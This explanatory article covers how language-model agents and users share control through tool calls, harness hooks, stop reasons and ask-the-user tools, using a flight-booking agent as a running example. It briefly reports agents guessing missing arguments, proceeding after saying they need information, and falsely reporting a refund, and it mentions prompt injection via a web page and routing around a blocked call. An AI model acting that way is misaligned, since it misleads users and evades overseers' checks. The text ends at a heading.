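# How tool calls and questions to the user divide control between a language-model agent and its user

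## What it means for a language model to have control

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks. It can search a database, edit a file, send an email or buy a ticket, and it can take several such steps in a row without anyone approving them. It can also stop partway and ask its user a question. The agent controls the next decision unless it asks the user to make it. This division matters because an agent that guesses wrongly can do damage, while one that asks about everything saves its user very little work.

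Suppose a user types "move my flight to Friday" to an agent with three tools. The search tool looks up bookings, timetables and fares without changing anything. The booking tool changes the reservation irreversibly. The ask tool puts a question to the user, waits for the answer and has no other effect. The request doesn't specify which flight to move if the user has two trips booked, which Friday departure to choose, or whether a higher fare is acceptable. Some of this missing information is in the airline's records, but only the user knows the rest.

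### The model, its tools and the harness

On its own, a language model produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, and repeats the calculation once the surrounding software has picked one and added it to the sequence. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in a survey of language models built into larger programs, treat the probability of a whole output as a product with one factor for each token. Written out, it is

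$$P(\text{output}\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\cdot P(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots P(y_N\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{N-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the tokens of the output. Each factor is the probability that the model gives to one token, in view of the prompt and the output so far. Nothing in the formula reaches an airline. A bare model can write "your flight is now on Friday", and the flight will stay where it was. Nor does the model carry anything over from one request to the next. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) puts it, a model alone has no memory between calls and no loop; it answers one prompt and stops.

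Lin and colleagues define a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the model, which the model uses by writing the name of a function and the arguments to pass to it. This structured text is a tool call. The definition is broad enough to cover a search engine, a second language model and a request to the user. So the ask tool is formally a tool like any other, even though a person provides what it returns.

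The harness, the program around the model, reads each tool call and runs it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, runs the tools, keeps track of the state of the task and repeats these steps until the task is finished. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets stricter conditions. Besides having the loop and the tools, a harness must manage which text the model receives at each step and include at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model following instructions.

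That last condition matters most for control. An instruction in the prompt such as "never book without asking" is more text for the model to process, and the model may or may not comply. Code that blocks the booking tool until the user presses a button works whatever the model writes. People use the word "harness" loosely. Hugging Face separates the instructions and tool descriptions, which it calls scaffolding, from the harness that executes things, while products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. The broad sense is more convenient for discussing who decides.

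### Control, turns and autonomy

A party has control at a given moment if its decision determines what happens next. In the flight example, the parties are the model and the user. The developer decided earlier which tools exist and when the harness must stop. The model "decides" to search when it produces the text of a search call, which the harness then runs. Using the word this way implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life.

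A turn is the stretch from a user's message to the point where the agent stops and waits for the user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the word similarly in its glossary for Claude Code, its programming agent, and allows any number of tool calls within one turn. But Anthropic's documentation for developers who build their own agents uses "turn" for a single round trip between model and tools. A job with twelve successive calls would be one turn under the glossary and about a dozen under the documentation. The longer unit is more useful for studying control because it ends when the next decision returns to the user.

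Autonomy is how much an agent does, and with what consequences, without a human decision in between. The definition needs both parts because twenty searches in a row have hardly any consequences, while a single booking can have significant ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes it from agency, the capacity to act intentionally. A program that runs calculations in the background without supervision may have high autonomy but little agency. In this account, seeking approval relates to an agent's autonomy, and altering an environment through tools relates to its agency.

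Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, instead treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, produced jointly by the model's behavior, the user's way of supervising and the product's design. This seems the better account for the flight agent, because the same software has much less autonomy with a user who approves every booking than with one who approves none. The design-based definition is still useful for comparing products that nobody has used yet.

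### Capability, permission and initiative

What a system can do, what it has permission to do, and what it does without being told are different things, though people often confuse them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses separate notation for the first two. $K_g$ is the set of actions that agent $g$ can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and surroundings. $A_{d,u,g}$ is the ceiling of authority declared by $u$, the person or organisation for whom the agent works. The authority in force at a particular time, $A_{\text{eff},u,g}^{(t)}$, lies within that ceiling and depends on further conditions. Enlarging $K_g$ does not change $A_{d,u,g}$, and neither does giving the agent a role such as "travel assistant".

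In the flight case, the stored password probably allows the booking tool to cancel the return trip or buy a seat in business class. Both actions belong to $K_g$, but the user asked for neither. The same framework also treats feasibility separately. If Friday's planes are full, the agent has the tool and the permission but still cannot book the flight. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction by grading an agent's inherent technical capability on a separate five-level scale, and it compares the upper levels to senior operators and managers.

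But permission is less precise than the notation suggests. A user who says "move my flight to Friday" may not have authorised a fare difference of 180 dollars. A permission system that checks only whether the agent may use the booking tool would allow the call, and the user might be furious. Permission to use a tool doesn't settle what the user meant by the request, which is one reason for the agent to ask questions.

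Initiative is what the agent does without being told. Suppose a user asks two agents with the same tools and permissions to "move my flight to Friday", and both find two bookings in the user's name. One asks which trip the user meant, and the other moves the earlier trip. This difference comes from the models' training and instructions, and could not be predicted from their tools or permissions. Anthropic describes an agent with minimal autonomy as one that executes exactly what a human explicitly requests, but this request is too vague to execute exactly. Some initiative is therefore unavoidable, and asking is one form of it. Anthropic notes in a footnote that stopping to ask the user a question is, in a sense, itself a form of agency, since the agent could have carried on.

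### Three versions of the flight assistant

The simplest version is a chatbot with no tools. It explains where to find the "change booking" page and warns about fare differences. The user handles all dealings with the airline and so keeps control over the reservation throughout. Bad advice from the chatbot does harm only if the user follows it.

A fixed script can change a traveller's flight. It asks for the booking reference, the new date and the preferred departure, requests a confirmation, and then books. The script may well contain a language model, for instance to turn "Friday" into a calendar date, but a developer wrote the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) calls systems that follow predefined code paths workflows, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A big advantage of the script is that everyone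 gets the same questions in the same order. But it asks for the booking reference even when the account holds only one booking. This is an example of over-asking, which means requesting something the system could have looked up or did not need. The script can also under-ask, which means guessing where only the user knew the answer. For example, if the developer never thought of travellers with a connecting flight, the script books without asking about the connection.

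The agent chooses at each step whether to search, book or ask. If it finds one booking and one Friday departure at the same price, it may finish the job without asking anything. If it finds two bookings, it can ask which one the user means and skip any question the records already answer. The number of questions therefore depends on the situation. However, this design doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask a necessary question before it books. That depends on the model's judgment, unless the harness enforces a confirmation.

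Lin and colleagues describe the same contrast in software repair. In a workflow named Agentless, the model lists the files that may contain a fault, selects the relevant passages, and writes several candidate fixes, always in that order. OpenHands, an agent, gives the model a terminal and a code interpreter and lets it choose its own steps. Lin and colleagues judge workflows cheaper and more predictable when the developer knows how to reach a solution, and agents better when situations are hard to anticipate. Changing a flight falls between these cases, since most requests are routine but some are unusual. A company that handled only date changes could reasonably prefer a workflow. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest system that works, which may mean not building an agent.

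*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways the user of an agent can still take part: supplying information the agent lacks, such as payment details or a constraint it could not infer; giving feedback or corrections; and taking control to override or halt an action. Three narrower terms are useful for the flight agent. Clarification is information about the task that the user supplies after the agent has started, usually because the agent asked. Approval is a yes or no to one tool call before it runs. Interruption is the user stopping or redirecting the agent while it works.

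### From direct manipulation to function calling

The argument over whether the user or the software should lead is older than language models. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* records a 1997 debate on the question, held at two conferences of interface researchers, between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. His central concern was that users take responsibility for what they do with a system, which he thought they would if it was predictable and they understood it and felt in control of it. Maes argued for software agents that know a user's preferences, take the initiative and keep running while the user does something else, because people had too much to keep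 track of and would eventually have to delegate.

Maes compared a software agent to a travel agent who buys a ticket based on what they know about the client. One of her laboratory's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A user could tell an agent to ask 12 dollars for a CD, accept no less than 9, and finish within two months, and the agent haggled within those limits. Maes granted that this meant giving up some control over details, as one does with a car mechanic, but insisted that users must never feel out of control. She and Shneiderman were closer than they were billed to be, and she called their approaches complementary. Shneiderman's demand for predictable, reversible actions has lasted, as has Maes's case for delegating in the first place. The flight agent's booking tool plainly fails to meet Shneiderman's demand.

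Marti Hearst, introducing Allen, Horvitz and colleagues' *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), defined mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which human and computer each contribute what they do best at the most suitable time. Either may lead, and the lead can change during a task. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a working example called LookOut, which examined each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then waited, asked or went ahead, depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks. The flight agent faces a similar choice, but LookOut handled only calendar tasks, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team had trained for that purpose on about a thousand messages.

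Language models made agents more general. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) prompted a model to alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as a Wikipedia search, so that each result informed the next step. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method's success rate exceeded that of specially trained systems by 34 percentage points on simulated household tasks and 10 points on simulated online shopping. *Toolformer* (Schick et al., 2023) trained a model to use tools. The model inserted trial calls to a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools into ordinary text, and was then trained on only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. With 6.7 billion parameters, it outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tasks.

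Those scores are out of date, since current models are far stronger, but the ideas have held up better. ReAct contributed the loop, and *SkVM* (2026), a study of how agents run on different harnesses, still describes agents as working in it. Toolformer showed that a model could learn when to call a tool, although it judged calls only by whether they helped predict text, and all of its tools were harmless to use. Neither system let the model ask a person a question.

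Commercial interfaces followed on 13 June 2023, with OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). Developers could now describe functions to two of the company's models in a standard format. OpenAI had trained the models to detect when a request needed a function and to return the function's name and arguments in a form that software could read. In the announcement's example, the model turns "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call to a function that sends email. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) observed the same day that this was effectively an implementation of ReAct. But it was more reliable, and any paying developer could build on it without writing their own prompts and parsers. OpenAI also advised developers to have the user confirm anything with consequences outside the conversation, such as a purchase, an email or a public post.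 The model would therefore choose the call, and each developer would decide whether to tell the user before it ran.

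## How a tool call moves control from the user to the model

Current interfaces still divide the work between model and developer as OpenAI's did in 2023. The user's request starts a series of messages between the harness and the model, and the user may see nothing until it ends.

### One turn, message by message

Suppose the user has a single booking, for Thursday 10 December, and types "move my flight to Friday". The harness sends this sentence to the model, along with the developer's instructions and a definition of each tool. A definition consists of a name, a description and a list of arguments, usually in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The definition of the booking tool could be:

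```json
{
  "name": "change_booking",
  "description": "Moves a reservation to another flight. Takes effect at once and cannot be undone.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_ref": {"type": "string"},
      "flight": {"type": "string"},
      "date": {"type": "string"},
      "max_extra_fare": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["booking_ref", "flight", "date"]
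  }
}
```

The "required" line makes three arguments compulsory. The fourth, the highest fare difference the user would accept, is optional. The model receives only this definition and the tool's results, never the code behind the tool. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, which makes sense because the model has little other information about the tool.

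In the format of Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, the first response might be:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "tool_use",
  "content": [
    {"type": "text", "text": "I'll look up your booking first."},
    {"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_1", "name": "search",
     "input": {"query": "current bookings"}}
  ]
}
```

No search has taken place yet. The stop reason tells the harness that the model stopped in order to call a tool. The harness runs the search and sends a second request, which repeats all the earlier messages (the model retains nothing between requests) and adds the result:

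```json
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call_1",
 "content": "KX4T2P: flight 218, Thu 10 Dec, 09:15"}
```

The model then requests a search for Friday departures. The result shows that flight 218 also leaves at 09:15 on Friday, at no extra cost. The third response contains the call that matters:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_3", "name": "change_booking",
 "input": {"booking_ref": "KX4T2P", "flight": "218", "date": "2026-12-11"}}
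```

The reservation changes when the harness runs this call. The harness returns the airline's confirmation, and the model writes "Your flight is now on Friday at 09:15" without requesting another tool call. The API gives this response the stop reason `end_turn`, the harness displays the text, and the turn ends. After the user typed five words, the harness sent four requests to the model and ran three tool calls before control returned to the user.

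### Why the model stops

Anthropic's *How tool use works* reduces the loop to a single rule: it runs the tools and continues as long as the stop reason is `tool_use`. OpenAI's *Running agents*, which documents the company's toolkit for building agents, gives nearly the same rule, under which a response is final if it contains text of the expected type and no tool calls. The model therefore keeps control by requesting another call, unless that call is a question to the user, and gives up control by requesting none.

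But a response can also end for reasons that have little to do with the task. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values:

| Stop reason | What happened | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_use` | The model requested a tool call | The harness, which runs it |
| `end_turn` | The model finished its response | Usually the user |
| `max_tokens` | The response reached the length limit in the request | The harness, which can raise the limit or continue |
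| `stop_sequence` | The model produced a string that the developer had chosen as a stop signal | The harness |
| `pause_turn` | A loop of tools on Anthropic's servers reached its limit | The harness, which can resume it |
| `refusal` | Claude declined to respond | The harness, which can try another model |
| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The response filled the context window, the most text the model can process at once | The harness |

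In most of these cases the harness can continue without the user noticing, but some need care. For example, a length limit can cut off a tool call partway through. Anthropic advises repeating the request with a higher limit, which is safer than making a booking with incomplete arguments.

The layout of the messages can affect when an agent stops. Anthropic warns that if the harness adds text straight after each tool result, Claude may return an empty response and end its turn. This happens because the history shows the user speaking after every result, and Claude continues the pattern.

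### What the harness can do with a call

Because the harness runs the calls, it also determines what the model learns from them. Educated Guesswork's tutorial *Let's build a tool-using agent* includes a tool for reading room temperatures that isn't connected to a thermometer. The surrounding code returns 25 for every room, and the model reports 25°C.

The harness can block a call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks, pieces of the developer's code that run before a tool does and can block or modify the call. When a call is blocked, Claude receives a rejection message instead of the result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Blocking one call doesn't withdraw the user's request, so an agent that also had a web browser could try to change the flight on the airline's website, which may not be what the developer intended.

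The wording of the rejection message therefore matters. OpenAI lets developers write their own, and its example tells the model that a human reviewer rejected the call and that it should ask for confirmation or propose something safer. The same wording may work less well with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, the company trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted third-party content. This is a sensible precaution against a web page that contains the words "cancel the return flight too", but it also applies to the developer's own instructions if they arrive in a tool result.

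Altering a call is less visible. The harness could set `max_extra_fare` to zero on every booking before passing it to the airline. Unless the result mentions the change, the model's closing message may describe the call it requested rather than the one that ran. The harness can also delay a call while someone decides whether to approve it. OpenAI's toolkit can save the state of a run and resume it later, but the Friday fare may have gone up by then.

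A harness can refuse any tool call, but the ready-made loop documented in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* runs tools whenever Claude calls them. Anthropic tells developers to write the loop themselves if they want human approval or conditional execution.

### Which tools exist and what they accept

The most direct way to limit an agent is to leave out a tool. Without `change_booking`, the flight agent could only recommend a departure. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes a setting, `allowed_tools`, that restricts a single request to a subset of the tools. A harness could allow only searches until the user has picked a flight, and then add the booking tool.

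Developers can limit the agent more finely by restricting a tool's arguments. The definition above lets the model choose any booking in the account. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already has, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no arguments because code supplies the order number. If the user opened the chat from the page of a particular trip, the flight harness could insert the booking reference in the same way, and the model could not move the wrong trip. For arguments that the model must choose, a developer can supply an enum, a fixed list of permitted values, such as only the cabin class the user has already paid for.

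Both companies also offer a strict mode, which makes calls conform to the tool's definition. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, Claude might return text where the tool needs a number, or omit a required argument. Strict mode guarantees the form of a call but not its content, so Friday 11 December and Friday 18 December are equally valid dates.

Some standard advice on tools can make it harder for users to keep control. Anthropic recommends merging related operations into a single tool with an "action" argument, because a model chooses more easily among fewer tools. A merged `manage_booking` tool could then view, change or cancel a reservation. The harness could no longer distinguish a harmless call from an irreversible one by the tool's name, and would have to inspect the arguments. Anthropic's agent toolkit supports such inspection. For example, a rule can permit only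 certain commands in a shell tool, which is the extreme case of a merged tool because it runs any command the model writes. For an action as hard to reverse as a booking, a separate tool seems worthwhile even though it gives the model more tools to choose from.

### The tool-choice setting

A developer can also specify, for each request, whether the model has to call a tool. The two companies offer the same basic options under slightly different names:

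| What the model must do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Decide for itself (the default when there are tools) | `auto` | `auto` |
| Call at least one tool of its choice | `any` | `required` |
| Call one particular tool | `tool`, with a name | `function`, with a name |
| Call no tool | `none` | `none` |

Under `auto`, the wording of the instructions still affects how often the model calls tools. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* suggests "Always call a tool first before responding" for developers who want more calls, and a milder sentence about using judgment for those who want fewer. These instructions only influence the model's choice, while the other options change what the model is able to do.

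OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models*, a notebook of worked examples, includes a request to GPT-5, a model from 2025, with `none` set. This turned the tools off for that request, so the model could only reply in text. When the user asked for the current weather in Toronto, it replied that it had no live access and listed some weather websites.

When a model is forced to call a function, it can't reply in words, so it can't ask the user a question. In the same notebook, the user requested "a weather report for Toronto", and OpenAI forced the model to call a forecast function that needs a number of days. The model filled in five, although the user had mentioned no number and the developer's instructions had told the model not to assume values. When it wasn't forced, the model called a function for current weather, which doesn't need a number of days. If a developer forced the flight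 agent to call `change_booking` as its first step, the model would have to supply a booking reference that it had never looked up.

On Claude models that accept forced calls, forcing a call also skips the reasoning that the model would otherwise write before acting. Most of the newest models don't accept forced calls. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists their removal among the changes that can break existing programs, and Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject them too. Anthropic recommends leaving the setting at `auto`, naming the tool in the instructions and switching on strict mode instead. The model will then probably make the call, but this isn't guaranteed, so the harness has to check that it did.

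By default, the model may request several calls in one response, committing to all of them before it sees any results. This is harmless for two independent searches, but when one call depends on another, the model may have to guess. For example, if it requested a booking together with the search for Friday flights, it would have to book without knowing what the search found. Anthropic's documentation from 2025 warned that Claude was likely to guess if a prompt told it to make dependent calls all together. Both companies let developers limit the model to one call at a time.

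### Step limits

A harness can cap the number of rounds in the loop. Anthropic's agent toolkit can limit both spending and the number of round trips that use tools, but sets neither limit by default. Anthropic considers running without limits fine for well-defined tasks, but recommends a budget for agents in production. In its documentation's example of an agent fixing failing tests, a limit of two round trips would have stopped the agent after it ran the tests and read the files, just before it edited anything. In OpenAI's toolkit, exceeding the limit raises an error unless the developer has supplied a closing message, such as a suggestion to narrow the request.

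These limits protect well against endless loops and runaway bills but poorly against bad actions, because they cap the number of steps regardless of what those steps do. In the flight example, a limit of two rounds would prevent the booking even if the user wanted it, and a limit of three would allow it. Either limit would allow an agent to guess everything and book on its first step.

### Where the tool runs

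The developer's own software runs the tools described so far, so it receives each call before anything happens. Anthropic calls these client tools. Anthropic runs a few other tools, including web search, web page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, and the loop runs there too. Claude can search, read the results and search again several times before the application receives any response. The response includes the calls and their results, but by then it is normally too late to refuse any of the calls.

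Developers can still set rules in advance. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes a cap on how often Claude may use a tool in a request, and lists of websites Claude may or may not visit. But developers give up the chance to look at a particular call and decide whether to allow it.

The server-side loop has its own limit, which is ten iterations per request by default. If Claude is still working at the limit, the API returns the unfinished response with the stop reason `pause_turn`. To continue, the application sends that response back unchanged, with no new message from the user. The application could use the pause to show progress or to give up, but it does not involve the user. Anthropic's sample code resumes the work for up to five requests in all, so it allows up to fifty iterations at the default limit. In 2025, Anthropic suggested that developers could modify a paused response to interrupt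 or redirect the work, but its current instructions are to return the response unchanged.

When Claude requests a server tool and a client tool in the same response, the API returns immediately without running the server tool, so that the application can run the client tool first. In this case the application sees the server call before it runs, which it normally does not. The API runs the server tool at the start of the next request, once the application has returned the client tool's results.

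Moving the flight agent's timetable searches to Anthropic's servers would reduce control only slightly, since a search changes nothing. But Anthropic's API can also connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for offering tools to models, and it runs those calls from the server side too. If the airline offered its booking tool this way, the reservation could change before the developer's code received the request.

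### When an argument is missing

Suppose the user types only "move my flight". The booking tool requires a date. The model can't find out by searching which date the user has in mind, so it can either ask the user or make up a date.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, models differ in whether they ask the user for a missing argument or infer it. Claude Opus is much more likely to recognise that an argument is missing and ask for it. Claude Sonnet might ask, especially if the prompt encourages it to think first, but it might also infer a reasonable value. In Anthropic's example, a user writes "What's the weather?" and the model calls the weather tool for New York.

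The passage may not describe the difference between Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 well, because it is almost word for word what Anthropic published in 2025, when the leading model was Claude Opus 4.1. In the older version, Anthropic also partly explained the difference. By default, it prompted Opus to think before using a tool, and prompted Sonnet and the smaller Haiku to use tools as much as possible. At least some of the difference therefore came from the models' instructions.

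The same model may either ask for missing information or guess it. In the Educated Guesswork tutorial, an agent running on Mistral Small, a model with roughly 20 billion parameters, received a request for "the current temperature" and had a tool that required a room name. On some runs it asked which room, and on others it filled in "living room", which nobody had mentioned. The model's default prompt already includes an instruction to ask when a request is unclear, and one of its examples is a question about the next flight to Tokyo. Later in the tutorial, the model called a heating tool without the required location, and the heating "came on" anyway because the code didn't check for the missing value.

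Developers can add their own instructions. The one in OpenAI's notebook begins "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions" and tells the model to ask if a request is ambiguous. With this instruction, GPT-5 responded to a question about today's weather by asking for the city, and to a request for a forecast over "the next x days" by asking how many. It also asked, unnecessarily, whether the user preferred Celsius or Fahrenheit. The tool's definition already included an instruction to infer the unit from the location, and the model chose Celsius when the user replied with only "Glasgow, Scotland". These are single runs in a tutorial, so they don't show how often a model behaves this way.

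If the model leaves the argument out, the harness can send back an error, but the model may not respond by asking the user for the missing value. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives the example of a result that reports a missing location. Claude then retries the call with a location filled in, and will make two or three such attempts before apologising to the user. This is convenient for a weather lookup, but when making a booking, a bare message such as "missing date" could prompt the model to invent a date.

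The developer's tool definition determines whether an omitted argument counts as missing. In 2025, Anthropic offered a prompt that told Claude never to call a tool with filler values for required arguments and never to ask about optional ones. Under that prompt, the flight agent would ask for a missing date but not about `max_extra_fare`, which is optional in the definition above, even though only the user can say whether 180 dollars is too much. The developer could make the fare limit required, but the model might then supply a plausible number instead of asking.

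The hardest case is one where no argument is missing. If the account holds two bookings, a call with either reference is complete and correctly formed, so strict mode has nothing to correct and the airline has no reason to return an error, even if the call moves the wrong trip.

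## How the model hands control back by asking

If the account holds two bookings, only the user knows which trip to move, so the user has to be asked. The question can come from the model, the airline's server or the harness. These options differ in how much of the work stops until the user answers.

| Route | Who starts it | What stops | What the user sees | How the answer returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
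| Plain text | The model | The loop ends | An ordinary message | As the user's next message |
| Blocking ask tool | The model | The loop pauses | A dialog, usually with options | As the result of the tool call |
| Non-blocking ask tool | The model | Nothing | A notice that a question is waiting | In a later message |
| Elicitation | The tool's server | The tool call | A form or a web link | In a repeat of the call |
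| Call returned to the developer | The harness | The tool call, before it runs | Whatever the developer's program displays | As a yes, a no or a corrected call |

### Asking in plain text

The model can write "You have trips on 10 and 14 December. Which one should I move?" without requesting a tool. OpenAI explains in an account of the agent loop that the message that ends the loop often answers the request, but may also be a follow-up question. The user's reply then starts the loop again. Asking this way needs no extra software, and the user can answer "both" or "forget it". But the harness receives the same stop reason as for a finished job, so a program that runs the agent overnight could record the flight as moved when the model had only asked a question.

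A plain-text question also doesn't stop the loop if the model requests a tool call alongside it. *Agent Claims it Needs More Info but Proceeds to Generate Answer*, a developer's post on the forum of LangChain, a library for building agents, describes what seems to be such a case. In response to one request, the developer's agent, which summarised log files, wrote that it needed a job ID, asked for more information, then called the summarising tool and returned a full summary. The tool didn't take a job ID as an argument. This probably happened because the loop continues whenever there is a tool call, whatever the text beside it contains. Telling the agent to generate only one message made the problem uncommon but didn't eliminate it.

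A needless question before a summary is only confusing, but with the booking tool, the user could read "Which one should I move?" after the agent had already moved one.

### The user as a tool

An ask tool lets the harness detect when the model is asking a question. In *Insert-expansions for Large Language Model Agents*, Göldi and Rietsche (2024) proposed a "user-as-a-tool" approach, in which the agent can consult the user in the middle of its reasoning, just as it consults a search engine. They worried that tool results could lead the agent away from what the user wanted. People often prevent this in conversation with what linguists call an insert-expansion, a short exchange between a question and its answer. For example, someone offered a souvenir asks the price before saying yes or no.

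The experiments appear in an earlier version, *Insert-expansions for Tool-enabled Conversational Agents* (Göldi and Rietsche, 2023). Göldi and Rietsche adapted LangChain's existing tool for consulting a human, mainly by giving it new names and descriptions. One tool was for clarifying what the user wanted, another for tailoring the answer to the user's needs, and a third for making the answer more appealing. Participants sent the same first message to two GPT-3.5 chatbots side by side, only one of which had these tools.

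In the first study, 71 people tried three scenarios and compared the chatbots on control, naturalness, suitability of the responses and satisfaction. Only one of the twelve comparisons significantly favoured the asking chatbot. People felt more in control with it when they wanted a recommendation. The effect was small, and one significant result in twelve is not much more than chance would produce. Written comments were more favourable to the asking chatbot, with 46% of participants preferring it and 17% preferring the other, based on a language model's classification of the comments.

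On the riddle-solving task, the ordinary chatbot scored 0.61 points higher for suitable responses on a scale from −3 to 3. Göldi and Rietsche report no significant difference, but they had planned the study around a one-tailed test, which can only detect an advantage for the chatbot that asks questions. A two-tailed t-test on their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.01 in favour of the ordinary chatbot.

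The second study gave 36 people a single recommendation task, choosing which of the United Nations' development goals to work on. The asking chatbot scored significantly better on control and naturalness, but not on suitability or satisfaction. In the example Göldi and Rietsche print, the ordinary chatbot searched a UN report twice and concluded that the report didn't name a most important goal. The asking chatbot searched once, asked for the user's field, was told "Finance", and recommended the goal on decent work and economic growth. This reply was more useful, but the recommendation didn't come from the report, because the chatbot's only search had found nothing.

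The chatbot that asked questions was always on the left of the screen, and Göldi and Rietsche treat the results as correlational. The studies also used a model that is now several generations old. They provide some evidence that people feel more in control when an agent asks them questions, but very little that the answers improve.

### Claude Code's three attempts

Anthropic added an ask tool to Claude Code after two other designs failed, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, written by Thariq Shihipar, who built the tool. Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them seemed to take users longer than it should.

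In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude explores a project and calls a tool to present a plan before it changes anything. Anthropic first tried adding a list of questions to that tool's arguments. This was the easiest change to make, but it confused Claude, which now had to deliver a plan together with questions about it. The user's answers might contradict the plan, and it was unclear whether Claude should then call the tool again. The flight agent would have the same problem if it submitted a plan to move Thursday's trip and asked in the same call which trip to move.

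Next, Anthropic instructed Claude to write its questions in a special text format, such as a bulleted list with the alternatives in brackets, so that the harness could find them and turn them into a clickable dialog. Claude usually got the format right, but it sometimes added extra sentences, left out options or abandoned the structure, which could leave the harness unable to build the dialog.

The third design was a separate tool, AskUserQuestion. Claude can call it at any point, though Anthropic's instructions particularly encourage it in plan mode. The harness shows the questions in a dialog and blocks the loop until the user answers. This solved both earlier problems, because the questions no longer came with a finished plan and the harness can directly read a tool call's fixed structure. Shihipar adds that Claude "seemed to like calling this tool", and that even the best-designed tool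 fails if the model doesn't understand how to call it. Anthropic gives no figures for any of the three designs, so it is unclear how much better the third one works.

### Inside an ask tool

In outline, the flight agent's question would look like this as a call to AskUserQuestion:

```json
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call_2", "name": "AskUserQuestion",
 "input": {"questions": [{
   "question": "Which trip should I move to Friday?",
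   "options": [{"label": "Thu 10 Dec, flight 218"},
               {"label": "Mon 14 Dec, flight 377"}],
   "multiSelect": false}]}}
```

The program returns the question's text with the label the user chose, and Claude continues. According to Anthropic, one call can hold one to four questions, each with two to four options. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar tool called `request_user_input`. Rao added it in a code change titled *Feat: request user input tool*, which allowed one to three questions and included an instruction for the model to prefer one unless several independent decisions were blocking progress.

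Choosing from options is quicker than answering an open question, but the right answer may not be listed. A question with room for four options can't show all five of a user's trips, and a user who wants to move both trips can't select both if the model has set `multiSelect` to false. Anthropic's remedy is an extra choice labelled "Other" that accepts free text, but developers using its toolkit have to add it to the dialog themselves. If they forget, the user can only pick a wrong option or find a way to exit the dialog.

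The tool may also be missing. A developer who restricts Claude to a list of read-only tools must include AskUserQuestion, or Claude cannot call it. It is easy to leave out, because someone listing safe tools is thinking about what the agent might damage. Claude can still ask in plain text, but a program built to receive questions through the tool may not recognise them. Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a job, cannot use AskUserQuestion, so a subagent that discovers the second booking must report it to the main agent or guess.

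### When speaking is also a tool call

snimu (2025), in *infinite tool use*, argues that a language model should output only tool calls, because tools can hold the state of the work while the model handles its immediate task. But if the harness forces a call at every step, the model can't finish or ask the user anything unless one of the tools lets it send a message.

OpenAI's *Using Tool Required for Customer Service*, a worked example for GPT-4 Turbo, gives the model two tools. One fetches instructions for the customer's type of problem, and the other, `speak_to_user`, displays a message. The harness stops calling the model only when it uses `speak_to_user`, so the same tool delivers questions, answers and goodbyes. The harness records the model's message as the tool's result, and the customer's reply arrives as a new user message, as it would after plain text. Because the tool doesn't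 return the customer's answer, it isn't quite an ask tool in the sense used so far.

This gives the developer a definite exit point, but the example shows that it doesn't guarantee the model will wait for an answer or report its actions truthfully. OpenAI instructs the model to get confirmation before a permanent operation such as a refund, and to make only one call per message. In the conversation about a stolen shirt, the model asks the customer to confirm the refund, then calls `speak_to_user` again to thank them for getting in touch before they can answer. The harness displays both messages. Once the customer agrees, the model reports that it has processed the refund, although it has no tool for refunds. OpenAI had told it to give confident answers with dummy values where it lacked access to a system, which is acceptable only in a demonstration.

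In another conversation, the customer asks about the policy on damaged goods, and the agent asks the customer to supply it. A bug in the code probably caused this. The tool returns the instructions for fraud whichever type of problem the model selects, so the model had no relevant instructions. A forced call ensures that the user gets a message, but the user may be the wrong person to ask.

### Questions that don't stop the work

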